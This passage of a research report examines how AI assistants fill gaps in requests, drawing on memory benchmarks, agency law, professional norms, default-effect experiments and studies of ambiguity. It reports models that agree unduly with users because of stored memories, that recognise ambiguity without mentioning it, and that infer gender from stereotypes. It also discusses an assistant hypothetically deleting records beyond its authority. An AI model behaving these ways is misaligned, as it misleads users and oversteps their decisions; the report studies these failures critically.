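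Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what the user had said, although the table ranks stereotypes as the weakest evidence and the user's own statements as the strongest. Even after users stated their gender, the probe on Llama indicated a different one in up to 38.6 percent of conversations whose topics clashed with stereotypes of the stated gender. In Gemma's answers to indirect questions, mentions of the stereotyped gender rose by 8 to 26 percentage points. If a user says he is a man and mentions that he designs clothes, the model has no reason to doubt him.

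These results need some caution because the conversations came from templates packed with stereotypes, which few real users would write, and the models are small by today's standards. A probe can also detect information that has no effect on the answers. It gave some odd readings, tending to classify users as children in neutral conversations with Llama and Gemma. The changes in the written answers are better evidence of harm, but they were smaller and less consistent.

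Neplenbroek and colleagues corrected much of this by adjusting the models' internal activity towards the group the user had stated. When users had stated no group, they tried to stop the models from guessing one by adjusting the activity towards "no information". This worked badly, and the models' answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

### What assistants do with memories

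Memory gives an assistant better evidence about what a user wants than a taste for miso soup does, because much of it comes from what users have said about themselves. Deciding when a memory is relevant is still difficult. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 500 invented cases, each with a question and a list of 4 to 16 memories. In 200 cases, some memories came from another part of the user's life and had no bearing on the question. In another 200, the question had an objective answer, but the memories recorded the user's beliefs or identity, which might lead a model to agree with the user. In the last 100, a good answer required the memories.

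Another model graded the replies. In the first two sets, each model answered every case three times and failed a case if even one reply misused a memory. The median failure rate was 53 percent for irrelevant memories and 97.8 percent for undue agreement. When memory was needed, the median model failed to use it fully 16.5 percent of the time.

These rates don't show how often memory goes wrong in ordinary use. The researchers searched for cases that made other models fail, and counting the worst of three replies pushes the rates up further. The differences between models are more informative:

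| Model | Misused irrelevant memories | Agreed unduly with the user | Failed to use helpful memories fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |

GPT-4o avoided irrelevant memories partly because it rarely used any memories. Claude Opus 4.5 did better, using nearly all the helpful memories and misusing irrelevant ones in fewer than one case in five.

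Filtering out memories whose wording doesn't closely resemble the question, before they reach the model, can block helpful memories along with irrelevant ones. In the researchers' tests, a strict filter cut the misuse of irrelevant memories from 50 percent to zero and undue agreement from 88 to 14 percent on average, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20 to 97 percent. Similar wording is a poor test of relevance. "Allergic to peanuts" doesn't look much like "ideas for Saturday dinner", but it matters more than a note about last Saturday's dinner.

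Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, treat the problem as one of pragmatics, the study of how people work out what a speaker means. Their system infers what the user likely means by the present request and uses a memory only where it fits. It resolved 80 percent of the bad cases they collected from a large commercial assistant. Similarly, a friend who remembers that you are saving for a house wouldn't bring it up when you ask what to cook.

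Invented cases can't show whether real users like the results. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had 87 people compare answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. For each question, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer using the person's memories and one without them. The researchers varied how strongly they encouraged the model to use the memories.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
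|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

With the middle instruction, people preferred the answers with memory from GPT-5.2 (44 percent to 35) and Claude (48 to 37), but preferred Gemini's answers without it (60 to 31). How a model uses memory seems to matter more than whether it has any. Each participant saw only the 15 questions, out of as many as 100, where memory had changed the answer most. Memory may have made little difference on the other questions, so the study doesn't measure memory's overall value.

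In the researchers' model of the clearest preferences, answers did better when they used relevant memories and well-supported assumptions, and worse when they assumed more about the user than the question warranted. Extra headings and greater length had larger effects than any of these, so some of the apparent preference for personal answers may be a preference for longer ones.

Developers who rely on automatic judges could easily miss this. In the clearest cases, people chose the answer with memory 45 percent of the time, while GPT-5.2 as a judge chose it 67 percent of the time and a widely used scoring model 81 percent. An assistant trained on such judges' ratings would learn to bring up the user's past more often than the user wants.

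A model fitted to the participants' own choices did better. It predicted 72.8 percent of the clear preferences of people it had not been trained on, compared with 55 percent for always choosing the answer without memory. This somewhat resembles Porat and Strahilevitz's scheme, with a sample of 87 people. There may be little room for improvement, because people are not entirely consistent. When ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later, they chose the same side only 68 percent of the time.

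## What a competent professional would do

Evidence about what a user wants helps only if the user has a preference. Someone who asks a plumber to fix a tap doesn't mention or worry about the washer size, because the plumber will follow the ordinary practice of the trade. A professional norm like this differs from a majority default because the plumber can use it to choose the right washer even though most customers have never thought about washers and have no preference to follow.

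### An agent's authority to fill gaps

Courts have had to settle disputes over how far a hired person may go. In law, an *agent* agrees to act for another person, the *principal*, under that person's control. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised the American rules in 2006 in the Restatement (Third) of Agency. Under section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces, an agent may do what the principal has said or implied, along with anything "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". The test is what the agent reasonably understands those objectives to be when deciding how to act.

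A courier who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but may not sell a house. Lawyers call the power to buy petrol *implied authority*. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that implied authority can also come from custom or from the agent's position. An auctioneer, for instance, may accept bids without asking because accepting bids is a normal part of the job.

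Section 2.02 also covers unclear instructions. If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning governs. Otherwise the agent should read the phrase as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, given the context. An assistant can follow the same order. If a user has explained that "the usual report" means two pages with no charts, the assistant should write that, even if most consultants write reports differently.

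In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) compare implied authority with the problem programmers face when they can't list everything a system should or shouldn't do. In their example, a principal wants a document sent overnight, to arrive by 10 a.m., for no more than $100. UPS charges $95 and the US Postal Service $75. An agent who chose UPS because of recent problems with the Postal Service would probably be acting reasonably, and wouldn't need to ask first. Spending $150 would exceed the limit, and the agent might have to pay the extra $50.

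Authority to do a job doesn't cover everything that comes up during it. Open Casebook describes a lawyer, hired for tax and estate planning, who signed an arbitration agreement that came with a client's hospital admission form. In 2018 a court held that the lawyer had no authority to sign it. An assistant booking a hotel room will often have to accept a page of terms, and one of them may likewise be unrelated to the room.

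An agent also has to follow the principal's wishes rather than improve on them. In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015) describes an agent as an extension of the principal, unlike a fiduciary such as a trustee, who may have to decide for themselves what is best. The agent interprets instructions as the principal would want at the time the agent acts. On this view, an agent asked for a resignation letter could mention the user's plan to buy a house, but should then write the letter.

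### Means and ends

Lawyers divide decisions with their clients more explicitly. The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct, which states adopt with their own changes. Under Rule 1.2, reproduced in the association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), a lawyer must follow the client's decisions about objectives and consult the client about means. The lawyer may also take any action the job implies. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 1.2 Scope of Representation* gives the example of filing necessary court papers. But the client decides whether to settle and, in a criminal case, whether to plead guilty.

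This suggests that an assistant can often rely on a professional norm to choose the means without asking the user, but not to choose the ends. Norms are based on what works, such as how deep the foundations of a garden wall should be, and a bricklayer usually knows that better than the client. They don't cover what a particular client is trying to achieve, including whether that client wants a wall.

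Lawyers have less discretion over means than this summary suggests. According to the official comments in the Minnesota Legislature's *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct*, clients normally defer to lawyers on technical, legal and tactical matters, but lawyers usually defer to clients on some questions of means, such as expense and harm to third persons. Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.4*, lawyers must also "reasonably consult" the client about how they will pursue the client's objectives. The D.C. Bar adds that sometimes there is no clear line between objectives and means.

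Two American murder cases show how hard it can be to tell a means from an end. In each, the defence lawyer told the jury that the client had killed, hoping to save him from a death sentence. The concession could be a means of keeping the client alive, or it could sacrifice an end if he most wanted to maintain his innocence. According to teaching slides from the University of Houston Law Center, the US Supreme Court distinguished the cases by whether the client had objected. McCoy strenuously objected and tried to fire his lawyer before the trial, and the Court ordered a new trial. Nixon did not object, and the Court held that the concession didn't by itself require reversal.

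Nixon's silence counted against him partly because his lawyer had explained the plan to him several times. When an assistant makes a choice without telling the user, the user has had no such explanation, so the assistant can't treat silence as agreement.

### A programming request

Suppose the owner of a shop asks a coding assistant to add loyalty points to the customer database, at one point per pound spent. The request leaves many choices open, including these:

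| Choice | Ordinary practice | What else it affects | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to call the new column | Follow the project's existing style | Almost nothing | Choose silently |
| Whether £9.99 earns 9 points or 10 | Pick a simple rule and document it | What the shop owes its customers | State the assumption |
| Whether to delete old orders from a closed branch | Keep records unless the owner says otherwise | Tax records, refunds, disputes | Leave them, or ask |

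The new column's name is clearly a matter of means. If the existing columns are called "customer_id" and "order_date", a competent programmer will name the new one "loyalty_points", even if they would have chosen another style for a new project. Asking the owner about it would only irritate them.

Deleting the old orders would be a choice of ends, even if a smaller database could make the change easier. The owner may need those orders for a tax inspection or a customer's refund, and by deleting them the assistant would be deciding that these purposes don't matter. The useful test is whether an action affects only how well the assistant does the job, or also something else the user may care about. Telling the owner afterwards wouldn't help if there were no backup, just as it didn't help with the non-refundable deposit.

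Professional norms also often include ways to proceed without knowing a missing fact, which a base rate can't provide. Even if 95 percent of shops never looked at such old orders again, a good programmer would make a copy or ask before deleting them.

Rounding falls in between because it looks technical but affects what the shop spends. If 100,000 purchases end in 99 pence, rounding up instead of down gives customers 100,000 more points, which would cost the shop £1,000 at a penny a point. The owner can change the rule in a minute, but may not discover it for months unless the assistant mentions it.

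### Role norms or estimated preferences

Some researchers would extend this approach well beyond technical work. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should design AI systems to follow norms suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, instead of trying to match a user's preferences. This goes against common practice. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

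To estimate preferences from choices, researchers often assume that the probability of a person choosing option c follows

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)]).

E[U(c)] is the option's expected value to the person, and β measures how reliably they choose what they value more. If β is zero, they choose at random. If β is 1 and one of two recipes is worth one unit more than the other, they choose the better one about 73 percent of the time. A system can infer the person's values from enough choices, but only if its assumptions about how people choose are right.

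Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people don't always have such values to find. Someone might be torn between a job in Lisbon and staying near their parents. If they found the two options equally good, an extra €100 a year in Lisbon would decide it, but for many people it wouldn't, because they can't compare the job and their parents on a single scale. A formula that gives each option a single number can't represent this. Preferences also change over time and depend on other people, so an assistant may find several sets of preferences and be unable to tell from preferences alone which to follow.

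They propose the ideal of a good assistant as a better target. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what a person wants, or carry a preference from one context into another without good reason. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision rather than pretending to know which option is best. It respects other people as well as the person's own values, which can take priority over an immediate request.

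They add that much existing training already works this way. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains models on people's choices between replies. These raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would enjoy it themselves, so their ratings are evidence about a standard.

The argument is persuasive where the user has no settled preference, but much still depends on preferences. Professional norms require a caterer to find out what the guests eat, but they don't determine the answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences, and that estimating them can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip. The two approaches may therefore lead to the same dish when a user asks for a dinner recipe.

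They differ more over the resignation letter, but the ideal gives no clear answer in that case. Respect for the user's deeper values favours mentioning the house, while the warning against trying to optimise someone's life favours just writing the letter. The role of general-purpose assistant is also new, so it lacks the long-established practice that a plumber can rely on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide the role's norms collectively, but an assistant has to answer requests before that happens.

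Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, defends methods such as RLHF because they improve models through local comparisons and repeated correction, without first describing a perfect outcome. In a later article, Pattison argues that critics mistake this for a weakness. Starting from an ideal is unnecessary, just as a cook can tell that one soup is better than another without knowing what the perfect soup would taste like. It can also mislead, because the option closest to the ideal may not be the best one available. An ideal assistant might ask five excellent questions, but if real users give up after two, an assistant that copied it would do worse than one that asked two and guessed the rest.

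This is a good defence of comparing and revising, but it only partly answers the role-norm argument. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that comparisons can be a way of learning what a good assistant does. The two sides still disagree about whether the ratings must be based on an account of good assistance.

It also matters who does the rating. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgement, raters who provide independent evidence about facts, and raters who have authority of their own. If the gap concerns safe wiring, ratings serve as evidence, and an electrician's are better evidence than a passer-by's. The public has a better claim to decide how formal a public service's assistant should sound.

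Another preference-based approach is the *assistance game*, which *AssistanceZero* (2025) develops for training assistants. The assistant and the user share a goal, but the assistant starts out unsure what it is and learns from what the user does, so it has a reason to find out more before filling an important gap. This avoids presuming certainty, but it requires a good model of how people respond to the assistant's actions. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which preferences a person has is different from being unsure whether they have a complete set at all. With the Lisbon job, the assistant could keep looking for a ranking that doesn't exist.

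### Where the comparison with professionals fails

The law doesn't treat an AI assistant as a hired professional. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that an AI system can't be an agent under American common law. The article uses agency law only to analyse the problem, and this report can do the same. The question about authority in section 2.02 is sensible even if no court would apply it to software.

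A human agent who overspends may have to repay the difference, and knowing this gives them a reason to be careful. Riedl and Desai point out that software faces no such penalty. If an assistant overspent by $50 on one delivery in ten and nobody repaid the money, the user would lose an average of $5 per delivery. The company behind the assistant could cover such losses, but that wouldn't give the software an incentive to avoid them. Until someone covers them, an assistant should ask about money sooner than a human agent would.

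Legal scholars disagree about how much of agency law can apply to AI agents. Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. *AI Agents are not ready* goes further and argues that AI agents can't fulfil an agent's duties at all, and that it is unclear who the principal is when trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what a system does. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, agrees that current law lacks adequate tools but would adapt it rather than abandon it. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of this literature, lists the scope of authority among the unsolved problems, because it can be hard to establish what the principal expressed and how much discretion the agent had.

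The last of these problems affects even simple requests, because a professional has usually met the client. A decorator choosing paint has seen the room and knows whether it is a damp bathroom or a dry bedroom, while an assistant may have only the question "What paint should I buy?" The decorator's norm is still sound, but the assistant lacks the facts to apply it.

Under the Minnesota comments, a client can authorise specific actions at the outset so that the lawyer doesn't have to ask each time. The lawyer can rely on this permission unless circumstances change materially or the client withdraws it. A coding assistant could similarly ask once whether it may delete temporary files it created, though that permission wouldn't cover the shop's old orders.

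Professionals also work where they are licensed, while an assistant answers people everywhere. Even within the United States, the wording of Rule 1.2 varies. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 1.2* (2015) begins with the lawyer's duty to seek the client's lawful objectives through "reasonably available means". Rules can differ more between countries. American electrical codes generally require a socket close to the bathroom basin, while British wiring rules keep ordinary sockets at least 2.5 metres from a bath or shower. No electrician could satisfy both in a small bathroom. An assistant that applies "standard practice" without saying so is therefore also assuming which country's practice the user needs.

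Finally, some norms mainly protect the professional. A surveyor may recommend specialist reports on the damp, the roof and the wiring of every old house, partly because a buyer who finds a fault later might sue. Other norms protect the client, such as an agent's duty of loyalty, which DeMott notes is deliberately hard to waive. An assistant can tell the two apart by considering whether a client who knew the reason for a practice would still want it. A buyer who has described a brown patch on the ceiling would want the roof report, while one who has only asked what a survey costs would rather have the price.

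## Which assumptions must be stated, and whether stating them helps

Even when an assistant follows good professional practice, the user may need to know which choices it made. OpenAI's Model Spec covers this under the heading "Do not lie", separately from its guidance on when to ask. OpenAI tells its models to be forthright about their knowledge, confidence and actions, especially "anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". It also treats deliberately withholding information as a lie if the information would materially change the user's understanding of the truth.

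Only an explicit instruction can override the duty to be forthright, which is not true of the guideline on assumptions and questions. If the user seems to be in a hurry, the assistant should shorten its note about a consequential assumption, but still include it. A developer can override the duty by giving such an instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells its assistant to hide which model it runs on, and OpenAI approves an evasive reply to a user who asks.

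OpenAI doesn't explain how to recognise what a reasonable user would find surprising or consequential. Its examples for this rule include confidential instructions, invented statistics for a satire and white lies, but none covers unstated assumptions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post by the blogger thezvi about an earlier version, complains more broadly that the examples are often too easy to show where the line should be.

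### Five tests for disclosure

Suppose a user asks an assistant to arrange a restaurant dinner for eight people to celebrate their mother's eightieth birthday, and lets it book the table and write to the guests. The assistant will make dozens of assumptions. Five tests can help it decide which to mention.

| Test | An assumption about the dinner | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Is it material? | Everyone can climb the stairs to the dining room | Mention the stairs when it reports the booking |
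| Would it surprise the user? | An eighty-year-old would like to eat at half past five | Point out the early time and give the reason |
| Can the user undo the result? | The party isn't a surprise, so the mother should get an invitation | Check before sending anything |
| Does someone else gain? | A restaurant that pays the booking service a commission is as good as any other | Disclose the commission |
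| Does it rest on a sensitive inference? | The user is pregnant, because they once asked about folic acid | Avoid relying on it, and don't announce it |

An assumption is material if knowing about it could change what a reasonable person in the user's position decides, a test similar to one used in medical consent law. Taken literally, this test covers far too many assumptions. For example, the user would choose another restaurant if this one were about to go out of business, but wouldn't want a note saying that the assistant assumed it would still be in business on Saturday. The assistant also has to consider how likely the assumption is to be wrong, as in the earlier formula. With an eighty-year-old guest, the stairs may well be a problem.

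Whether a choice is surprising depends on what the user would expect from the request. The assistant doesn't need to comment on a dinner booking for half past seven. If it says only "I've booked a table for dinner on Saturday", the user will picture an ordinary dinner time, for the same reason that a hearer pictures an ordinary pyramid on Levinson's red cube. Not mentioning an unusual choice can therefore mislead the user, even if the reply is true.

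Whether the user can undo the result mainly affects whether the assistant should raise a choice before acting or afterwards. Once the mother has read the invitation, the surprise can't be restored, so the assistant has to ask first. If the choice is reversible, a note afterwards may be enough. The user still needs that note if they wouldn't otherwise find out about the choice, because they wouldn't know to undo it.

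The commission matters even if the restaurant is as good as the others, because it gives the user a reason to check the assistant's judgement. OpenAI bars its models from pursuing hidden goals that influence their answers unless there is "disclosure and consent at the relevant authority level". That level may be the developer's rather than the user's, so this wording alone doesn't guarantee that the user will be told about the commission. Paid ranking raises the same problem in shopping.

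### Where the tests conflict

The duty to be forthright can conflict with the need to protect sensitive information. If the assistant writes "I chose this restaurant for its alcohol-free drinks because you're pregnant" and the user forwards the message to the family, it may reveal the pregnancy. If the assistant uses the inference without saying so, the user can't correct it or object to it. The simplest solution is to choose the restaurant without using the inference. If the menu is mostly raw fish, the assistant can mention that some guests may need to avoid it, which is useful to the whole group and doesn't single anyone out.

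Some facts are surprising but make no difference. The user might be surprised that the assistant compared 140 restaurants in four minutes, but they have no decision to make about it. OpenAI's phrase "surprising or consequential" would include this fact if read literally. A more sensible reading leaves out surprises that the user has no reason to act on or care about. The assistant also needn't mention a material fact, such as the stairs, if the user chose the restaurant and has eaten there many times.

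The test of who gains is also too broad if the assistant applies it to everyone who benefits. The restaurant gains from any booking, and so does the taxi driver who takes the guests home. The user needs to know only about gains that could have influenced the choice, such as a payment to the company that runs the assistant.

The five tests therefore shouldn't carry equal weight. Materiality, adjusted for the chance of error, is the best general guide to whether the assistant should state an assumption. Reversibility determines whether the note can wait until after the action. If a choice would surprise the user, the assistant should reconsider it, because it may have misunderstood the request. The assistant should disclose a financial interest even when it thinks the choice makes no difference, because the interest is a reason to doubt that judgment. Before deciding whether to state a sensitive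 inference, the assistant should decide whether to use it at all.

### Why an assistant shouldn't state everything

An assistant could avoid these judgements by listing every assumption it made. For the birthday dinner, the list might include the time zone, the currency, the language of the invitations, the size of the table, the dress code and the stairs. But the user might then miss the mention of the stairs among the other items.

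Listing extra assumptions can hide the one that the user needs. Suppose a reader takes in the first three items on a list and skims the rest. If the assistant lists ten assumptions in random order, the reader has a 30 percent chance of taking in the one that matters. If the assistant puts that one first, or mentions nothing else, the reader will see it.

*Designing Consent*, a field experiment that randomly varied the cookie banners people saw on websites, found that many users dismissed the banners without making an explicit choice. When a banner put some options behind extra clicks, users shifted strongly towards the ones that were easier to reach. These findings are a reason not to put an important assumption at the bottom of a long reply or behind a "show details" button, where users may miss it. The comparison is only suggestive, because a cookie banner interrupts people who are trying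 to do something else, whereas someone arranging a birthday dinner has a reason to read the reply.

OpenAI recommends that when the details are extensive, the model summarise the key points first and offer a fuller record on request. For the dinner, the summary could be "I've booked Rosa's for half past seven on Saturday. The dining room is up a flight of stairs. If that's a problem, Bellini's has a table on the ground floor." The user learns what the assistant assumed, why it matters and what to do if it is wrong. The summary has to mention the stairs because many users will never ask for the fuller record. The list of 140 restaurants can be left for that record.

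### How defaults influence choices

A user who reads a note may still leave a poor assumption in place. Psychologists and economists have for decades studied a similar situation, defaults, where an option takes effect unless the person chooses another. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each study compared people who got an option unless they declined it with people who got it only if they asked for it.

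On average, the default had an effect size of d = 0.68. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If each group's results follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.68 places the average person in one group above about 75 percent of the other. In studies with a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised the share of people who took it by about 27 percentage points.

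The effect varied widely around this average. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect and two showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Chance differences in who took part explained only about 2 percent of the variation. Defaults had more influence on purchases than on other decisions, and more influence when people were likely to see the default as a recommendation or as something they already had.

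People often come to an assistant for advice, so they probably see its defaults as recommendations, which would make those defaults influential. But Jachimowicz and colleagues relied on two trained raters to judge, from each study's design, whether people would see the default as a recommendation. Their findings about why defaults work are therefore less certain than their estimate of the average effect.

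### Whether disclosure weakens the effect

*Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested whether telling people about a default stops it from influencing them. Graduates of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the *New York Times* completed a hypothetical advance directive, a form that records which medical treatments a person would want if they became too ill to say. For five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube, the form already had an answer ticked. This answer favoured comfort for some participants and prolonging life for others.

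Some participants learned about the ticked answers before they filled in the form. Others learned afterwards and then filled in a second form with nothing ticked. The table gives the average share who chose comfort across the five treatments.

| When people learned about the default | Comfort already ticked | Prolonging life already ticked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not yet learned | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
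| Before choosing | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| After choosing, on a second, blank form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

The default influenced people less when they were warned about it in advance, but it still had an effect. It even affected what they chose on a blank form, where keeping the first answer was no easier than changing it. The warning also told people that others had received the opposite default, so they had little reason to see theirs as a recommendation. An assistant that writes "I've assumed you'd like the tasting menu" doesn't remove the impression that it is recommending that menu.

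Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, found that telling people what a default was for did not reduce its effect. In one of their seven experiments, they offered people at a university free hot chocolate. When whipped cream was the default, everyone took it without a sign explaining the default's purpose, and 90 percent took it with one. When the default was no cream, 6 percent asked for cream without the sign and 2 percent with it. Across four other experiments, the default's effect was d = 1.29 with disclosure and 1.16 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

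Disclosure did change what people thought of whoever set the default. In a scenario about renting a flat, participants rated the landlord's choice of default as slightly fairer when he explained its purpose (5.58 out of 7, compared with 5.25). In another scenario, participants were more willing to deal with the landlord again if he explained the default before they chose rather than afterwards. A company could likewise earn trust by having its assistant state its assumptions, even if this didn't help users correct them.

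Steffel and colleagues reduced the default's effect by asking some participants to write a brief note before choosing about why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each feature of the flat, such as an appliance. Among people who only read the disclosure, those who had the upgrades by default ended up with 4.4 more of them than those who had to request them. The difference was 2.4 among people who also wrote notes. The researchers suggest that a default leads people to think mainly of reasons to keep it, and that considering both options together changes this, while a warning doesn't.

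### Challenges to these findings

White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, object to describing default effects as "law-like" because results vary so much between studies. They tested whether decision time explains some of the variation. In four experiments, one of them preregistered with a nationally representative sample, defaults had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide. When people had more time, the advantage was trivial or absent.

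This is hard to reconcile with a follow-up test in which Steffel and colleagues made people spend at least a minute considering their preferences. The default had as much influence as before. The requirement may have changed little, because people spent an average of 4.1 minutes with it and 3.6 without it. But both groups showed a large default effect, which neither should have shown if a few minutes were enough to remove it. The type of decision may matter as well as the time. Developers can't yet assume that users will correct a poor default if they have time to think.

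A disclosure may also have more effect when it points out a conflict with what the person wants. Chew (2023) reported in a conference poster that people resisted when told about a default that went against their preferences, and that this resistance affected whether they chose to learn how to record their own wishes for future care. This preliminary evidence suggests that "you usually avoid set menus, but this restaurant serves nothing else on Saturdays" might get more attention than "I've assumed a set menu is fine".

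None of these experiments compares a stated assumption with an unstated one. The participants could see the options whether or not anyone explained the default's purpose, but if an assistant says nothing about the stairs, the user can't see that there was anything to decide. The experiments are better evidence about what happens after a user has read the note.

At that point, it matters whether the assistant has assumed a fact or a preference. The user knows whether their mother can climb stairs, and will probably speak up if she can't. They may have no fixed view about the tasting menu, so they may accept it even if they would have chosen to order separately had the assistant offered both. The advance directives fit this pattern. In the study by Loewenstein and colleagues, about 80 percent of people chose comfort as the overall goal of care, whichever option was already ticked on the form.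 The default did affect their choices about individual treatments, on which they probably had less settled views.

A short note therefore works better when the assistant is unsure of a fact than when it is unsure of a preference. If the preference matters, the assistant should put the options side by side: "The tasting menu is £70 a head, and ordering separately would be about £45. Which would you like?" This takes longer to read, so it isn't worth doing for minor preferences, such as the colour of the napkins.

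### What research agents do with a gap

Notes can also help users only if assistants write them. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* tested three research agents on questions with details missing. Its data on what people leave out come from questions that three junior researchers asked one of the agents over two weeks and then reworded because the answer wasn't good enough. In 176 cases, the final version added information. The first version had omitted the scope of the question, such as a place or period, in 45 percent of these cases, a precise technical term in 37 percent, and a preference about the answer in 33 percent.

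The researchers then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing tests. A model graded each answer against the needs stated in the full question. The table gives the results for the largest test when the researchers removed all the details they could.

| Agent | Score with the full question (out of 100) | Score with details removed | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness of the gap |
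|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 79.1 | 29.4 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 61.0 | 21.5 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.0 | 33.4 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

In most conditions, an agent that recognised a gap was more likely to state an assumption than to ask. GPT-5.4 was an exception, though it asked much less often when only one kind of detail was missing. Behaviour also varied with the type of question. On another test, DR Tulu stated an assumption in 51 percent of cases and showed no awareness of the gap in 48 percent.

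The scores fell partly because the researchers graded the answers against the full question, which the agents never saw. No agent could reliably guess everything the researchers had removed, so the scores show how much a user can lose when an agent guesses, rather than how badly the agents reasoned. Removing only the user's preferences lowered scores less than removing the scope or the technical terms, and the drop was often not statistically significant.

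The agents' citations remained about as reliable when the researchers removed all the details. The share of DR Tulu's cited documents that supported its claims went from 50.5 to 50.9 percent, and GPT-5.4's went from 70.9 to 68.8 percent, neither a significant change. One question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A reader who checked the sources might find that they supported every sentence and still not realise that the report answered a different question.

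In three of the four conditions (scope, terms, preferences or everything removed), answers that stated assumptions lost more quality than answers that showed no awareness of the gap. The researchers suggest that the agents may have noticed mainly the harder gaps. When a gap was mild, an agent could often guess the right interpretation without recognising that anything was missing. Stating an assumption may therefore not be what made the answers worse.

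Suppose, for example, that 80 of 100 gaps are mild and lower the score by 10 points each, while the other 20 are serious and lower it by 40. An agent notices half of the serious gaps and states an assumption only for those ten. Those answers lose 40 points on average, while the other 90 lose about 13. Stating assumptions then appears to lower scores sharply, even though it has no effect on them.

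The comparison also leaves out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can read the note and ask for a correction. The researchers graded only the agent's first answer. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to give people the same answers with and without the notes and count how many eventually got what they needed.

### Whether models recognise a gap

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models recognise ambiguities they don't mention. They used 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which human annotators had labelled as ambiguous. A question like "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because it has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. They asked ten models to answer the questions and, separately, to say whether each one was ambiguous.

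Nine of the ten models correctly identified 55 to 80 percent of the ambiguous questions, but no model asked for clarification more than 4.9 percent of the time when answering them. Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise an ambiguity without revealing it, and suggest that training rewards direct answers more than clarifying questions.

The models' errors on clear questions make this conclusion less certain:

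| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions where it asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

Qwen labelled clear questions ambiguous almost as often as ambiguous ones, so its judgements barely helped to tell them apart. GPT-4.1 and Claude could distinguish them to some extent. A model asked whether a question is ambiguous can nearly always produce a second meaning, but this doesn't show that it had detected one while answering.

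The study probably also undercounts helpful replies. It recorded whether a model answered, refused or asked a question, but not whether it stated an assumption. A reply that named the actress in each film would have counted as a plain answer, even though it handles the ambiguity well. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* adapted its method and added a category for stated assumptions. All ten models in the earlier study are from 2025 or before, so the rates may not hold for current models.

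Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them even less likely to ask. The rate at which Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked about ambiguous questions fell from 2.3 to 0.3 percent. GPT-4o's rate of recognising ambiguity also fell, from 80.3 to 62.4 percent. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat supporting text as a sign that they can answer the question. If so, a model that can search the web may be less likely to recognise that a request is ambiguous.

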